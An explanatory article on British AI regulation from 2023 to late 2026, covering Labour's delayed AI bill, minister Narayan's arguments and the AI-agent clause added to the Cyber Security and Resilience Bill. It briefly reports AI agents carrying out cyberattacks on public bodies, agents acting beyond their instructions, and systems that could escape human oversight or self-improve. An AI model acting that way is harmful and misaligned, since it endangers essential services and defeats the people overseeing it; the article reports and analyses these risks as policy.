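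It also found that powerful developers could pass legal liability on to the organisations using their systems, which were often less able to prevent harm. The government had described much the same problem in an example it gave in February 2024. The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

These findings weaken the fourth claim more than the other evidence weakens the first three. A defender of waiting could reply that Parliament might close each gap by amending equality or data protection law instead of passing an AI bill. That would work for a known gap in a field that has a regulator. In a June 2026 Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a peer asked the Labour minister what happens in a field with no competent regulator. The minister replied that regulators must balance consistency against the needs of each sector,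 which did not answer the question.

Lord Harper, a former minister in Sunak's government, still opposed a single AI regulator in that debate. But he now supported "a relatively short piece of legislation" that would give existing regulators a duty to adopt the principles. Sunak's government had proposed a similar duty in 2023 but never introduced it.

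## Did Labour reverse the policy?

Labour promised to reverse the policy but has not yet done so in law. Its 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI models, but ministers put off a bill to introduce them in 2025, and by October 2026 the AI minister was arguing that none was needed. That month, however, the government added a clause on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves) to a cyber security bill, which was still before Parliament in early December.

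### From the manifesto to the King's Speech of 2026

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This narrow promise would have done little for Ms Smith in her claim against the accountancy firm. It covered roughly the same developers as the possible duties Sunak's ministers had outlined in February 2024, but Labour promised to legislate, whereas the Conservatives had set conditions for doing so.

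The wording softened within weeks. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. Its list of bills included a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but none on AI. Ministers later set out the cyber bill's measures in the *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement Command Paper* (2025).

Labour broke most clearly with Camrose in November 2024, when Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State at DSIT, told the Financial Times's AI summit that a law would come within the next year. Camrose had spoken at the summit a year earlier. The newspaper reported that the law would turn the voluntary testing agreements with AI companies into legal obligations and put the AI Safety Institute at arm's length from ministers.

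The bill did not appear. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had meant to publish a short bill before Christmas that would require companies to hand over their large models for testing, but that it was now unlikely to appear before the summer. Unnamed Labour sources told the paper that the government wanted to align with President Trump's administration and worried about putting off AI companies. Publicly, the government said it was still refining its proposals and would consult on them. If the sources were right, Labour was delaying for much the same reason as Camrose, who had also feared driving investment away.

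By June 2025, according to the Guardian, Kyle wanted a broader, "comprehensive" bill in the next session of Parliament, covering copyright as well as safety. Adding copyright made delay more likely, because the Lords had just spent months fighting the government over copyright and AI while debating a data bill. A short bill on testing could have gone ahead without settling that dispute.

Ministers meanwhile gave Parliament answers similar to Camrose's. When a peer asked in February 2026 whether the law dealt adequately with cyber threats from AI, Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that "a range of existing rules" already applied, such as data protection, competition and equality law (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Camrose had given the Lords almost the same list in November 2023. The King's Speech that opened the next session on 13 May 2026 carried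 over the unfinished cyber bill, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026), but the government still did not introduce an AI bill.

In September 2026 the Guardian reported that ministers under Keir Starmer, the prime minister until that summer, had explored making companies submit models for testing before release, but that the work had lapsed. This is consistent with the newspaper's report of February 2025. It suggests that Labour did more than repeat a slogan, although exploring a policy is much less than drafting a bill. The plan would have mattered because testing by the AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) was still voluntary.

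### Narayan's case against a bill

Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT in July 2026. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that by 22 July peers were asking an urgent question about the abolition, and the government was under pressure to explain its plans for AI and science. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet, which raised the status of the job but did not settle whether the government would legislate on AI.

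Calls for AI legislation increased that autumn, after reports that agents built by American AI companies had carried out cyberattacks on public bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had also resigned, accusing AI companies of failing to act responsibly.

Narayan resisted legislating. He told the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control, and that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". His two reasons, Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

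Narayan's second reason is wrong as he put it. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". The law does not forbid training as such. Developers risk a lawsuit from the owners if they train a model on copyrighted work without a licence, but they can use licensed material or their own. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI, which makes an image generator. By the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence of training in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim. British copyright law therefore offers little protection against models trained abroad and sold in Britain.

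The first reason has a similar weakness. The agents that alarmed MPs came from American companies, so it hardly mattered whether Britain could build one. Narayan made this point himself on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He said developers were distributing capable models openly, which made it "impossible to be an isolated island".

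### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

In the same speech, Narayan made his most quoted promise, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and immediately added, "And we won't look to law alone." He did not announce an AI bill or say what would make one necessary, whereas Camrose had offered a test in 2023. Narayan sounded much more worried than Camrose had, and he could cite a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. A single sentence in Labour's manifesto had promised both a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes and the rules for AI developers.

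Narayan used an example from the Industrial Revolution to explain why laws were not enough. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed four factory inspectors. He argued that a government needs experts who can enforce the rules, and the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical specialists. But the comparison works against his argument, because an Act of Parliament gave the factory inspectors their powers, including the right to enter a mill, while the institute had no comparable right to examine a model.

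Narayan's written statement to MPs that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), shows how much still depended on goodwill. He wrote that the government "cannot rely solely" on AI companies to judge their own risks. Yet officials had spent the previous few weeks in talks with the companies and the US government to keep the institute's pre-release access to models. They succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, among other models.

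Most of the statement concerned measures that needed no new law. Two pilot schemes had used AI to find and fix 1,352 security flaws in the software of 18 departments, and ministers would extend the work. Officials would also plan how to respond when an AI agent caused serious harm. The only legislative proposal was to strengthen the cyber bill, then in the Lords, against "AI cyber and loss of control risks".

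### The clause on AI agents

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025, updates 2018 rules that require providers of essential services, such as energy, health and water, to protect their computer systems. In a Lords debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, a minister explained that the bill extends these rules to large data centres, firms that control the electricity use of smart appliances, and large and medium companies that run other organisations' IT. Regulators could also designate a company as a "critical supplier" to one of these organisations.

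Under the bill, a regulated organisation must tell its regulator about a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). These duties cover significant breaches of security even when the service keeps running. A water company might therefore have to report a break-in to its network by an AI agent, even if the agent did no damage. The agent's developer would have no such duty unless it was also a regulated organisation.

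The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October, a week after Narayan's statement, and the Lords agreed to it on 26 October. It was the first text in a British bill aimed at AI agents getting out of control. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

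The clause sets few rules itself. It lets ministers make regulations later, and the government said it would consult industry on them. Parliament can approve or reject such regulations but normally cannot amend them. The regulations could create powers to inspect companies and test their systems, and set penalties for companies that refused to cooperate. In October 2026, a company could not have worked out from the clause what it would eventually have to do.

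It is also hard to say what would trigger the rules. In his written statement, Narayan described the danger as agents that "behave unexpectedly or act beyond their instructions". Taken literally, that covers an agent that deletes the wrong file as well as one that attacks a hospital. A workable rule needs a threshold between the two. Narayan also wanted organisations to report near misses, but it is unclear what would count as one for an AI agent. An agent that probes a network for weaknesses and then stops may have been about to attack, or may have been running a requested routine check.

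*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, which MPs proposed in the Commons earlier in 2026, would have let ministers obtain "last-resort" powers in an AI emergency. It also called for reports on the causes of such emergencies, including systems that could "escape human oversight". The government's clause concerned understanding and preventing incidents, and ministers still had no general power to stop a company from running or releasing a dangerous model.

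The AI clause went from publication to agreement in the Lords in seven days, which somewhat weakens the argument that Parliament cannot keep up with AI. Ministers moved this quickly because a suitable bill was already going through Parliament and because they left the difficult questions for later. The bill as a whole had been in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

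### Does it reach foreign developers?

The most disputed point about the clause is whether it covers foreign AI companies, which matters because Britain has no developer of general-purpose models to rival the American and Chinese companies. Smith argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that the clause could give ministers power over AI companies anywhere in the world. If an energy company or a data centre used an AI model, the developer could count as a critical supplier. Ministers would then have broad discretion to inspect the developer, make it test its models and punish it for refusing. Smith worries that foreign companies would respond by releasing their best models late in Britain, or not at all.

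The bill's wider design partly supports this. The organisations it newly regulates are covered if they provide the relevant services in Britain, wherever they are established, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*.

Becoming a critical supplier is harder than Smith suggests. In the bill as ministers introduced it, a regulator could designate only a company that supplied a regulated organisation directly. That could exclude developers of open-weight models, whom Smith includes, because anyone can download and run those models without dealing with the developer. The regulator also had to find that a problem with the supplier's systems could disrupt the organisation's service, and that the disruption would probably have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. An AI company that sold an electricity network the model running its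 control room might meet that test, but one whose chatbot drafted the network's press releases would not.

Narayan's written statement also suggests a narrower aim, which was to protect essential services. He promised to discuss the proposals with "the operators who would need to deliver them", which suggests that the duties would fall on electricity and water companies. But a statement of purpose does not limit a power once it is in an Act, so a later minister could use it more widely. Smith is probably right that the clause could reach some foreign developers, but probably wrong to imply that it would reach most of them. The number would depend on the regulations.

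Enforcement would be another problem. Most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's "jurisdictional reach", according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). A British fine would deter a company with customers and offices in London much more than a Chinese developer that gives its model away.

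Smith's complaint about scrutiny was fair, because the government introduced the clause at the last stage when the Lords could substantially change the bill. But the prediction that 26 October would be the only real chance for either House to examine the clause was too pessimistic, because the bill still had to return to the Commons.

### The bill in November and December

The bill had its third reading in the Lords on 2 November. MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and made changes of their own, which the Lords were due to consider on 7 December, according to Business Quarter.

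On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, the MPs who scrutinise the department of that name, reported that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It listed ten gaps, including that the government had no legal right to see models before release, that it had no power to halt their deployment, and that developers did not have to report incidents. Labour's promised law would have filled the first of these three gaps. The committee, which has a Labour chair and a Labour majority, wanted targeted legislation and a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm.

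Burnham answered questions from senior MPs on 30 November. He warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction and called this "a dangerous tipping point", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wanted an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under it, developers would tell governments about risks, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check their work.

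His plans for Britain were more modest. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and pointed to £500 million in the Budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting public services. He asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the AI Security Institute's help. The legislation he promised was the cyber bill, with a further amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. He did not announce an AI bill, so Britain was seeking international commitments that it had not yet put into its own law.

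### Camrose in opposition

Camrose became a shadow minister for science, innovation and technology in September 2024, so he questioned Labour ministers in the Lords on subjects he had once answered for. In January 2026 he remarked on the speed of AI, which he had also cited in office as a reason to wait before legislating.

Camrose lost his seat in April 2026, when a new Act removed the remaining hereditary peers from the House of Lords, and returned in June with a life peerage as Baron Berry. He was still a shadow minister at the cyber bill's second reading in the Lords on 14 July, but left the post on 22 July. He no longer spoke for his party on AI when the Lords agreed to the clause on AI agents in October.
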